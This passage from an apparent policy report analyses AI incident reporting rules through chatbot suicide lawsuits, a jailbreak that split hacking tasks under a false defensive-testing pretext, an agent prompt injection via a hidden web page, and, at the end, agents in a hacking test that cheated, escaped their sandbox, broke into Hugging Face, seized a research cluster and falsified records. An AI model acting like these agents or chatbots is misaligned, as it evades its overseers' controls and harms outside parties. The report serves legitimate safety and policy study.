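| Report by the 15th of the next month | Other crashes with property damage expected to exceed $1,000, or less if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | None |

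Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the reporting period begins when the company has "notice" of a crash, which can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report the crash whether or not it has verified the information or agrees with it.

The 2025 amendment relaxed the reporting terms by extending the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes and adding the $1,000 threshold. Only one company now has to report each crash, unless another has materially different information. In its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA explained that duplicate reports had provided "little investigative value" and sometimes caused confusion. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that under-report.

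NHTSA's older early-warning rules require manufacturers to report a death only if someone has alleged a defect. NHTSA found this inadequate for automated driving, because a fatal crash could go unreported if nobody had blamed the vehicle. The problem is probably worse for chatbots, since a bereaved family may not know that the person had been using one.

When deciding whether to report an event, makers of medical devices have to consider only whether the device may have played a part. Under the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, they have 30 days to report information that reasonably suggests a device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines this to include events in which the device may have been a factor, even through user error. The manufacturer need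 not report an event if someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device played no part. It must keep the basis for that conclusion on file, where inspectors can check it. After filing a report, the manufacturer must investigate the cause, if necessary by contacting the hospital or testing the device.

### Standards that require a judgement about cause

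The EU AI Act's phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" is stronger. The European Commission's 2025 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets it for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medicine. Under the guidance, an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This includes harm that results from someone else's decision, as when a physician chooses the wrong treatment because a system misread a scan. The guidance expressly excludes general-purpose models, but it is the best available indication of how the Commission reads the phrase. The EU's code of practice requires only reasonable suspicion.

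California, New York and Illinois use "materially contribute" in their definitions of catastrophic risk, but none specifies how large a contribution must be to count as material. A developer could accept that its model helped an attacker and still argue that the help was minor.

California's "materially contribute" standard is usually harder to meet than the Commission's test, but not always. Suppose a gang has two programs, either of which would have broken into a hospital's network, and uses the one a model wrote. The attack would have succeeded without the model, so the Commission's test isn't met, but the model's contribution was clearly material, so California's is. If a model merely gave the gang the name of the hospital's software supplier, that might meet the Commission's test but not California's.

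### A death after months with a companion app

Suppose an adult spends four months talking to a character in a companion app, which simulates a friend or partner. The app's maker licenses the model from a developer, but wrote the character's personality and designed the notifications that bring users back. The user withdraws from friends, mentions suicide to the character several times, and dies by suicide an hour after their last exchange.

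The family may find the conversations if they can unlock the phone. The coroner knows how the person died but may never hear about the app. The app maker has the full history and the character's instructions, but it can see only that the account is inactive, not that the user has died. The model developer has the text that passed through its interface, perhaps with no name attached and no way to link sessions. Its filters may have flagged a message about suicide, but it can't see how the app works. But only the developer could notice similar conversations in three other companion apps that use its model.

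| Causal standard | Who uses it | Would the death be reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| "Implicated" | AI Incident Database | Yes, once someone alleges a link |
| In use at the time | US order on automated driving | Depends on the time window; an hour is too long for the 30-second rule |
| "May have caused or contributed" | US device rule | Yes, unless a qualified person can rule the app out |
| "Directly or indirectly leads to" | EU AI Act | Only if the person would probably have lived without an incident or malfunction; under the code, reasonable suspicion of this is enough |
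| "Materially contribute" | California, New York, Illinois | Not on the evidence likely to be available by the deadline, and one death is below the threshold anyway |

A time window works for cars because a crash happens at a known moment and many vehicles record whether the automation was on. A conversation can affect someone for weeks, so any window would be arbitrary, and a long one would include many coincidences. If an app has 10 million users and they die by suicide at about the US rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, there will be about 1,400 suicides among them each year even if the app has no effect. A rule could require some sign of a connection in the conversation, such as talk of suicide, but that is close to asking whether the app may have contributed.

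Another problem is that the EU's wording requires an "incident or malfunctioning". The draft guidance describes a malfunction as a system failing to perform as intended or as documented. A character that expressed affection and discouraged the user from logging off may have been working as its maker intended, so it may not have malfunctioned.

None of the five standards separates the model's part from the app's. To do that, investigators could rerun the recorded conversations without the character's instructions, or with a different model. Drug reports similarly record whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug and returned when they restarted it, but investigators can rerun a model thousands of times, which they can't do with a patient. Investigators would learn which component produced the harmful replies, but not what the person would have done without them. They would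 also need the app maker's instructions and the developer's exact model version, and neither company has both. Requiring this attribution before anyone files a report would therefore produce very few reports.

The app maker should probably file first, because it has the conversations and the family is most likely to contact it. It should also send the report to the developer. Hospitals already do this with medical devices, reporting deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and normally reporting serious injuries to the manufacturer alone. The developer should then file its own report if it has different information to add, such as similar cases in other apps. NHTSA applies this rule to crashes involving more than one company. The state laws on frontier models impose no such duty on a company that only licenses a model.

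### Cause in the chatbot lawsuits

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* resembles the companion-app case. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI app over the death of her teenage son, Sewell. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) explains why the judge allowed the claim that Google was a "component part manufacturer". Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model, substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, and provided cloud infrastructure. Google responded that it did not create, design or manage the app or any component of it, as reported in ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

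Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* reports that the ruling also described the harmful interactions as possible only because of the app's alleged design defects. But at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that either company caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a finding about cause, and the death would never be reportable under a rule that required one.

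Whether a developer helped integrate its model into a product is also a poor test for who must report. Under that test, a developer that helps a customer build an app is more exposed to liability than one that sells access and asks no questions, even though the first is better placed to notice problems. A reporting rule built on the same test would reward developers for knowing less about their customers' products.

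In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the cause of death is still in dispute even though OpenAI made both the model and the app and has the chat history. The family of Adam Raine, who was 16, argue that ChatGPT coaxed him into killing himself, according to Futurism. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back in Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports OpenAI's argument that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times. The family and their lawyer blame OpenAI for releasing the GPT-4o model despite concerns about flattery and safety, while OpenAI says he disguised his intentions to get around its warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Much of this could be true at once. The two sides disagree about what would have happened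 without the chatbot, which chat logs can't establish.

Cause may be easier to trace when the harm is physical. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit that the parents of a woman with epilepsy filed in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If she followed it, doctors could assess whether the lower dose led to her death. The same month, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health.

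All these allegations would probably meet the device standard of "may have caused or contributed". A company that denies in court that its product caused the harm, as OpenAI does in the *Raine* case, could hardly tell a regulator that the product materially contributed to it. But the company could report that the product may have contributed and still deny causation in court.

### Deliberate misuse

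The drug rule covers even deliberate overdoses, so a user's bad intent doesn't make an event unreportable. The Commission's draft guidance is narrower. It limits causation to the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and excludes harm from users' wrong and unexpected use. This exclusion should be small for general-purpose models, because developers publish lists of prohibited uses and can hardly call those uses unexpected. OpenAI's filing in the *Raine* case nevertheless blamed "unforeseeable use", among other kinds of misuse, while also citing terms that prohibit content about suicide and self-harm. A reporting rule shouldn't let a company argue both that a use was unforeseeable and that its terms prohibited it, even though lawyers often plead inconsistent alternatives.

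In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had misused its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The attackers had split the job into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

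The attackers are to blame for the campaign, and the model supplied much of the skill. But the safeguards' failure is the most useful thing to report, because the developer can fix them and other developers may have the same weakness. The EU's code of practice comes close to requiring this report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists cyberattacks among the breaches with a five-day deadline. The root-cause analysis must also cover any failure or circumvention of the developer's safeguards. In California, the campaign would probably not have been reportable, because nothing suggests that it caused deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and people approved its main steps.

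The safeguard test would also exclude trivial cases. If a fraudster asks a model to translate a polite email and then uses the translation in a scam, the model has done nothing its developer would want to prevent. The harm is attributable to the user, and the agency would learn little from a report about it.

Sometimes, though, the user's intent may have come partly from the model. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. If that is true, a developer that classified the case as misuse would leave out ChatGPT's role in her delusions, which is more worrying than the plan.

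### Agents and open-weight models

When an agent causes harm, it can be hard even to say where the event took place. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They describe an agent incident as a trajectory, a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and uses of memory that may involve several models. The combination of tools and data that led to the harm may never have existed during testing.

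For example, a building firm might use a purchasing agent that runs on one developer's model. A supplier's sales agent, running on another developer's model, reads a web page in which a criminal has hidden instructions. The sales agent then sends the building firm false bank details, and the purchasing agent pays $200,000 into the criminal's account. Both models may have contributed to the loss. It would not have happened if either model, the web host or the bank had not been involved, but it is unclear whether each contribution was material.

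To reconstruct the payment, investigators would need to know what each agent read, what it stored in memory, which tools it called and which tasks it handed to other agents. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, writes to memory or delegation. The companies' clocks may not be synchronized, and an attacker who corrupts an agent's memory gradually might go unnoticed until after the logs are gone.

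Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish safety reports, which concern harm that an AI system does to outsiders, from security reports, which concern harm that an attacker does to the system's operator. The false payment belongs in both categories, since an attacker manipulated one company's agent and another company lost the money. An agency that separates the two could receive only part of the account through each channel. When several companies report the same crash, NHTSA gives their reports a shared incident number. Doing the same for AI incidents would let each company report its own part without first agreeing on who was responsible.

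Shared numbers don't help if nobody is monitoring the model's use, which is often the case with open-weight models, since anyone can download and run them. NHTSA has a milder version of this problem with driver-assistance systems. Manufacturers of privately owned cars may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and a company with better data links may report more crashes because it knows about more. The developer of an open-weight model may have no data link, so California's reporting deadline, which runs from when the developer discovers an incident, may never start.

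Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that copies itself between computers and adapts its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, no model company would see the traffic. The victims could report the attack, but they might not know which model powered it, so a form that required the model's name would exclude them.

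Open weights also make it harder to decide whose model caused a harm, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety features, as Gailmard and colleagues warn. The original developer would still be a cause under the Commission's test if the harm was impossible without its release, but under a material-contribution test the developer could argue that the person who removed the protections was responsible. Either way, the company that put the modified model into a product is more likely to hear about the harm, so it makes sense to require that company to report too.

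### Does a weak standard blame developers unfairly?

Developers reasonably object that, under weak causal standards, a company whose product was merely present could be named in reports of hundreds of deaths it did nothing to cause. The usual reply is that a report is not a finding of fault. Device makers, like drug companies, may deny that a report is an admission. The Commission takes the same position on serious incidents under the AI Act, although act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

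The reply is legally correct but incomplete. A disclaimer covers only the conclusion, so a plaintiff who obtains a report may still learn from its facts what the company knew and when. Publicity is another drawback. NHTSA publishes crash reports with the companies' names and warns readers that it hasn't adjusted the counts for the number of vehicles or the miles they drove. Companies can also ask it to withhold their account of what happened, so the public may see a crash without the explanation. If an agency published chatbot reports this way, a developer that looked hard for users in crisis would appear more dangerous than one that didn't look.

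That is a good reason to publish reports carefully, for instance by releasing totals with usage figures, but a weaker reason to raise the causal standard. Under a strong standard, filing a report comes closer to admitting fault, so companies have more reason not to file, and those that do file look guiltier.

For deaths and serious injuries, "may have caused or contributed" seems the best of the five standards. It is loose enough to cover the companion-app death and the chatbot lawsuits, and it gives companies a documented way to leave out coincidences. Because it would produce more reports than the stronger standards, it needs a sensible severity threshold. It also needs people qualified to rule out a product as a cause. The device rule relies on doctors, nurses and engineers for this, but no profession yet has much experience judging whether months of conversation with a chatbot contributed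 to a suicide. Until one does, companies should report such deaths when the conversations give any reason to suspect a link.

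## Should near misses count?

The causal standards in the chatbot cases matter only after a death or an injury. A reporting rule limited to those cases would miss every occasion when the same thing went wrong and nobody got hurt. In October 1974, the crew of an airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline told its own pilots about the incident. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), airlines had no system for passing such warnings to each other.

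An AI developer can easily end up in the first airline's position. It finds that its model did something dangerous, fixes its own product, and has no particular reason to tell competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

Near misses are also far more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. An agency that collects near-miss reports has more incidents to learn from and can start before anyone is hurt. This matters most for the catastrophes in the US state laws, because waiting for several to happen before studying them would allow too much harm.

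Banking and aviation already take near misses into account. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the Basel II banking framework uses near-miss data in risk management, and that international aviation standards require near misses to be investigated without blame. AI rules are less settled. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

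### Do near misses and disasters have the same causes?

The idea that small accidents foreshadow large ones goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who analysed an insurance company's records for a 1931 book on industrial accidents. For every serious injury, Heinrich counted 29 minor injuries and 300 events with no injury. He also argued that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes. If he was right, a factory that prevents enough small accidents will also prevent deaths.

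The evidence for this is poor. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) explains that nobody can check Heinrich's figures because the original data are not available, and that later studies produced quite different ratios. In British figures, construction had 3,569 no-injury events for each reportable injury, while food manufacturing had 48. Injury rates have also fallen much faster than death rates since the 1990s, which is hard to explain if injuries and deaths have the same causes. Poor reporting of injuries may account for much of the gap, since a death is harder to hide. Marriott's *triangular fallacy* argues that there are few if any causal links between minor and major accidents, so work on the minor ones draws attention away from the real dangers.

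Still, some near misses share a cause with a disaster. *Beyond the Safety Triangle* repeats an example from Hale, in which an object falls from a crane and may kill the person below, graze them or miss. The outcome depends on where the person was standing, so an investigator can learn nearly as much from the miss as from the death. The investigator would learn nothing about the crane from a cut finger on the same site. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* also cites several studies in which analysing near misses and acting on them reduced later serious accidents.

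The criticism of Heinrich is a good reason not to use the number of near misses to predict disasters, or to collect trivial errors in the hope of preventing grave ones. For example, teaching a chatbot to invent fewer book titles probably won't make an agent less likely to delete a hospital's records. But the criticism doesn't apply to the crane case. A near-miss rule for AI should therefore select events by the harm that the same failure could easily have caused.

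### Turning "could have caused harm" into a rule

US nuclear operators have 60 days to report any event listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system*. Some entries are simple matters of fact, such as an unplanned activation of the emergency cooling system. The broadest entry covers anything that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of equipment needed to shut down the reactor, remove leftover heat, control radioactive releases or limit the effects of an accident.

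An operator therefore has to work out whether the equipment could have done its job, not how close the plant came to a meltdown. For instance, the South Texas Project plant reported in June 2024 that two sets of chilled-water equipment at one reactor were inoperable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists this case in *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*. Operators don't have to report a single failed component under this entry if backup equipment in the same system was available.

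Aviation law defines incidents much more vaguely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* counts any occurrence short of an accident that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". But operators have to notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, only of incidents on a list, including in-flight fires, flight-control failures and the loss of more than half of certain cockpit displays. Some entries are near misses in the ordinary sense, such as a collision-avoidance alert that the pilot had to obey to avert a substantial risk of collision. Operators must notify the board immediately, but they file a full report on an incident only if the board asks for one. A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Service difficulty reports*, requires some operators to report faults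 as small as a false fire warning in flight.

Medical devices are probably too varied for one list of faults, and the device rule in the eCFR uses a general test instead. Besides events that may have harmed someone, a manufacturer must report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to play a part in doing so. UTMB, a Texas medical university, defines a malfunction in its *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* as a failure to meet performance specifications, including every claim on the label, or otherwise to perform as intended. It considers a malfunction reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote". Because the test concerns a recurrence, a malfunction can be reportable even if a nurse or luck protected the patient this time.

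General-purpose models have even more varied uses than devices, so the recurrence test probably suits them better than a list of faults. But the nuclear rule's focus on safeguards is worth copying. Developers build safeguards with specific functions, such as keeping an agent within its permissions or alerting staff when it exceeds them. It is easier to establish that an event could have stopped one of these safeguards from working than that it could have led to a catastrophe.

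### A tenfold overdose

Suppose a hospital uses a tool built on a general-purpose model to draft prescriptions from doctors' notes. A doctor writes 1.0 mg of morphine for a small child in pain. The tool drops the decimal point and suggests 10 mg, the doctor signs without noticing, and the pharmacist catches the error before the drug leaves the pharmacy.

Neither the US state laws nor the EU AI Act would require a report, because nobody was harmed, though in the EU the event might later appear as supporting data in a report about another patient. If the tool counts as a medical device, the device rule probably would require a report, because the tool failed to do what its maker intended and next time the dose could kill a child. The maker would also have to investigate the malfunction under that rule. Not all clinical software counts as a medical device.

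Requiring the model's developer to report is harder. The developer never promised that the model would copy doses correctly, so the model may not have malfunctioned under the device definition. A rule for developers would have to drop the malfunction requirement and keep the test of what would happen if the event happened again.

With a language model, investigators can partly measure this by running the same notes through the tool many times. Suppose the tool prescribes ten times the right dose once in 500 similar prescriptions, and pharmacists miss one such error in 50. Then one prescription in 25,000 will reach a patient with that error. These figures are invented, but the hospital, the toolmaker and the developer could calculate real ones if they shared what they know.

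Near misses may go unreported. A pharmacist who corrects a prescription has little reason to tell anyone, because making corrections is part of the job. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* describes a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. Of these nurses, 70.5% had seen at least one near miss in the past year, but only 30.8% of those who had seen one had formally reported one. In *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, near misses made up 26.3% of reports, far below the share of harmless events in Wei and Heim's hospital example. Such differences may reflect reporting habits and definitions more than safety.

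### Filters, people and luck

Harm from an AI system can be averted in different ways. A chatbot starts to write instructions for making a nerve agent, and a filter blocks the reply. An AI agent tidying a hospital's servers issues a command to delete patient records, and an engineer who happens to be watching cancels it. In a third case, the agent issues that command when nobody is watching, but the command fails because the agent mistyped the folder's name.

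A large developer's filters probably block harmful replies all the time, and a block usually means that the safeguards worked as planned. Similarly, nuclear reactor operators need not report the failure of one component when a backup was available. But they must report an unplanned emergency shutdown, even though that is also a safeguard working, probably because such shutdowns are rare and mean something has already gone wrong. A blocked reply should also be reportable if the filter was the last safeguard left and the reply could have helped someone kill many people.

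The cancelled deletion is a near miss because the command would have deleted the records if the engineer hadn't stopped it. The classification is less clear when a product asks a person to approve each risky command, since a refusal can look as routine as a filter block. But people approve such requests out of habit, so a developer shouldn't assume the next person will refuse. The pharmacist in the overdose case was also a planned check, and under the device rule that check doesn't excuse the toolmaker from reporting.

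The mistyped command is the clearest near miss, because no safeguard worked. It fits a definition already used in health care. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* describes near misses as potential adverse events that timely detection or "just sheer luck" prevented. Near misses where only luck prevented harm are also the hardest to discover. Nobody intervened, so the event will come to light only if someone reads the agent's logs.

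*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and security tests involving AI agents, draws a similar line. It leaves out generic text-only jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) unless a concrete security or safety control failed. It also separates cases where an agent acted from those where a person acted on its output. That distinction is useful for near misses because a doctor and a pharmacist each had a chance to catch the overdose before it could hurt anyone, while an agent can delete records before an engineer has finished reading the command.

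### A test based on the developer's own claims

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, March 2025) proposed another way to make near misses checkable. A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the system does not pose unacceptable risks, such as helping with bioweapons or large cyberattacks. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that document, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one.

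For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help a technical person who isn't a cyber expert to intercept communications at critical infrastructure. If the developer then finds that the model guided an attacker through doing this at an electricity substation, that is a reportable incident, whether or not the power went out. The agency could investigate and require all relevant developers to strengthen their defences, so the warning would spread more widely than the one in 1974 did.

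Ortega prefers this to the OECD's "could plausibly" test for hazards. Suppose a developer learns that someone will use its system to help flood a water plant's computers with traffic. If the staff on call include no cyber or water experts, they may not know whether a disaster could plausibly follow. If the developer had written a case in advance, it would have settled much of that question while it had time to consult experts.

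The proposal partly solves the problem that a general-purpose model has no specification, by treating the developer's safety claims as one. But as Ortega acknowledges, it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That brings back some of the vagueness, because deciding whether an event weakens a broad claim is not much easier than deciding whether it could plausibly lead to harm. Ortega also leaves open how strong the evidence must be to weaken a claim. The overdose would fall outside the scheme because it does not threaten national security.

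### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In the nine industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, reporting is generally mandatory for severe harm and tends to be voluntary for near misses. They argue that voluntary reporting can fill the gaps that mandates leave, because severe harm is rare and knowledge of smaller events is scattered among many people. The usual model for voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US government set up after the TWA crash.

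Most reports come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helps pay for the programme, and NASA runs it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the programme.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, if a pilot breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within 10 days, the FAA may still find a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Since accidents don't qualify, the waiver mainly rewards people for reporting near misses. NASA also removes the identifying details from each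 report and then destroys the original.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and if it describes a hazard, NASA can alert those who could fix it. After one alert about its taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that crews would not mistake a closed area for an active one.

The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, and NASA said in April 2026 that it generally receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports.

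Copying ASRS for AI would be difficult. Few companies joined the railroad version, and Wei and Heim say some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. They also note that the FAA runs other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. The incentive to report would also have to change, because an engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose and probably fears the employer more than the regulator. Protection from dismissal would therefore matter more than a waiver of fines.

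### Vagueness, volume and self-incrimination

Almost any output could have harmed someone, and companies are good at exploiting loose wording. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers responded when US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. The carmakers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles over the problems it had disputed.

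Regulators can narrow a near-miss rule without abandoning it, as the NRC did in the nuclear industry. When it proposed a new entry for its list of reportable events, commenters objected that operators would have to screen every component failure. According to the Federal Register (2000), the commission kept the entry but limited it to a single cause that could have disabled equipment in two or more safety systems. NRC staff argued that the phrase "could have prevented" had worked for many years in other entries, and expected the changes to produce fewer reports overall. The NRC has still had to issue extra guidance on what counts as a "degraded or unanalyzed" condition. An AI agency would have far less experience, so it would need to publish worked examples from the start.

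Report volume is a more serious worry for AI than for reactors. The chiropractic guidelines quote a World Health Organization warning that the number of reports may be overwhelming if institutions ask for all errors. ASRS offers some reassurance because its experts screen a great many reports, but few lead to action. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. A mandatory AI rule could limit reports by excluding routine filter blocks and covering only events that could have caused death or serious injury. Lesser near misses could go into the voluntary tier that Gailmard and colleagues propose.

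The hardest objection to answer is that a near-miss report can incriminate the company that files it. A near miss usually has no victim to sue the developer, so the report may look harmless at first. If the same fault later kills someone, the report is proof that the company knew about it. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from disclosure in lawsuits. They also warn that companies afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records.

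Anonymity would not help much. Only a few companies train frontier models, so rivals could often guess which one had filed, whereas NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands. It would be better to stop plaintiffs from using the near-miss report itself as evidence, while still letting them obtain the underlying logs and emails. The protection should lapse if the company does nothing about the fault. Otherwise, a company could ignore a known danger and use its report to avoid the consequences.

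## Should events and discoveries during testing count?

Developers learn a lot about a model's faults before any customer uses it. They give it hard tasks, often with its usual safeguards switched off, and study what it does. In the pharmacy case, the developer might have found the dosing fault this way a month before release. Neither the US state laws nor the EU rule would have required the developer to report it, and an agency would have little use for a report on every fault that engineers found and fixed.

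Testing can produce three kinds of serious result. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a nerve agent. This reveals a hazard, but no event has occurred yet. An agent can misbehave during a test, for instance by cheating on a task, without affecting anything beyond the developer's own computers. A test can also affect people who never agreed to take part in it. A single series of tests can produce all three, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026.

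### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a flawed program and had to exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking to see the most the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. The agents had no internet access, only an internal service that supplied software packages.

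The problems began in training, weeks before that test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note in the package service on 12 May, asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same service. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know about the agents' improvised message board or its importance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

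On 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but by 8 July the agents had a new one.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody had shown to be possible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents worked out within hours how to produce the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined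 the attack.

The agents got in with login details they had found exposed online and with software flaws nobody had known about. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. A week later it disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

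METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so they could establish what the agents did and, from the agents' written reasoning, much about why. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, concentrating on the last week. It left out the earlier events in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's cluster, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

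The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That is a large omission for a reporting duty, because deadlines run from when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI had warnings in May and June that it either overlooked or judged to be minor. METR has since said that a full investigation would include tracing the behaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

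### Did California's law cover it?

At a hearing in the California State Assembly on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Comparing the facts with the act's four kinds of critical safety incident mostly supports Snow's view.

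| Kind of incident | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury | No known death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack is on the act's list, but nothing suggests more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, with no known death or injury | No |
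| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Agents falsified some records of their own actions | Arguable |

SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its clause on deception, but some coverage gave the simpler explanation that the act does not apply to evaluations at all. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the act "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". The article describes the reporting duty as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and so omits the deception clause.

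California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where the behavior is deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The other three kinds of incident have no exception for tests, so if an agent escaped from an evaluation and someone died as a result, the developer would have to report it. The report must also state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, a requirement that would make little sense if the act covered only models on sale.

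ExploitGym tested hacking, so the exclusion probably does not apply to agents that falsified records during the test. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with the safeguards off is designed to make models get around all kinds of controls. But under that reading, almost nothing an agent did in a cybersecurity test could be reportable. Also, the first message board appeared during training runs, which are not evaluations.

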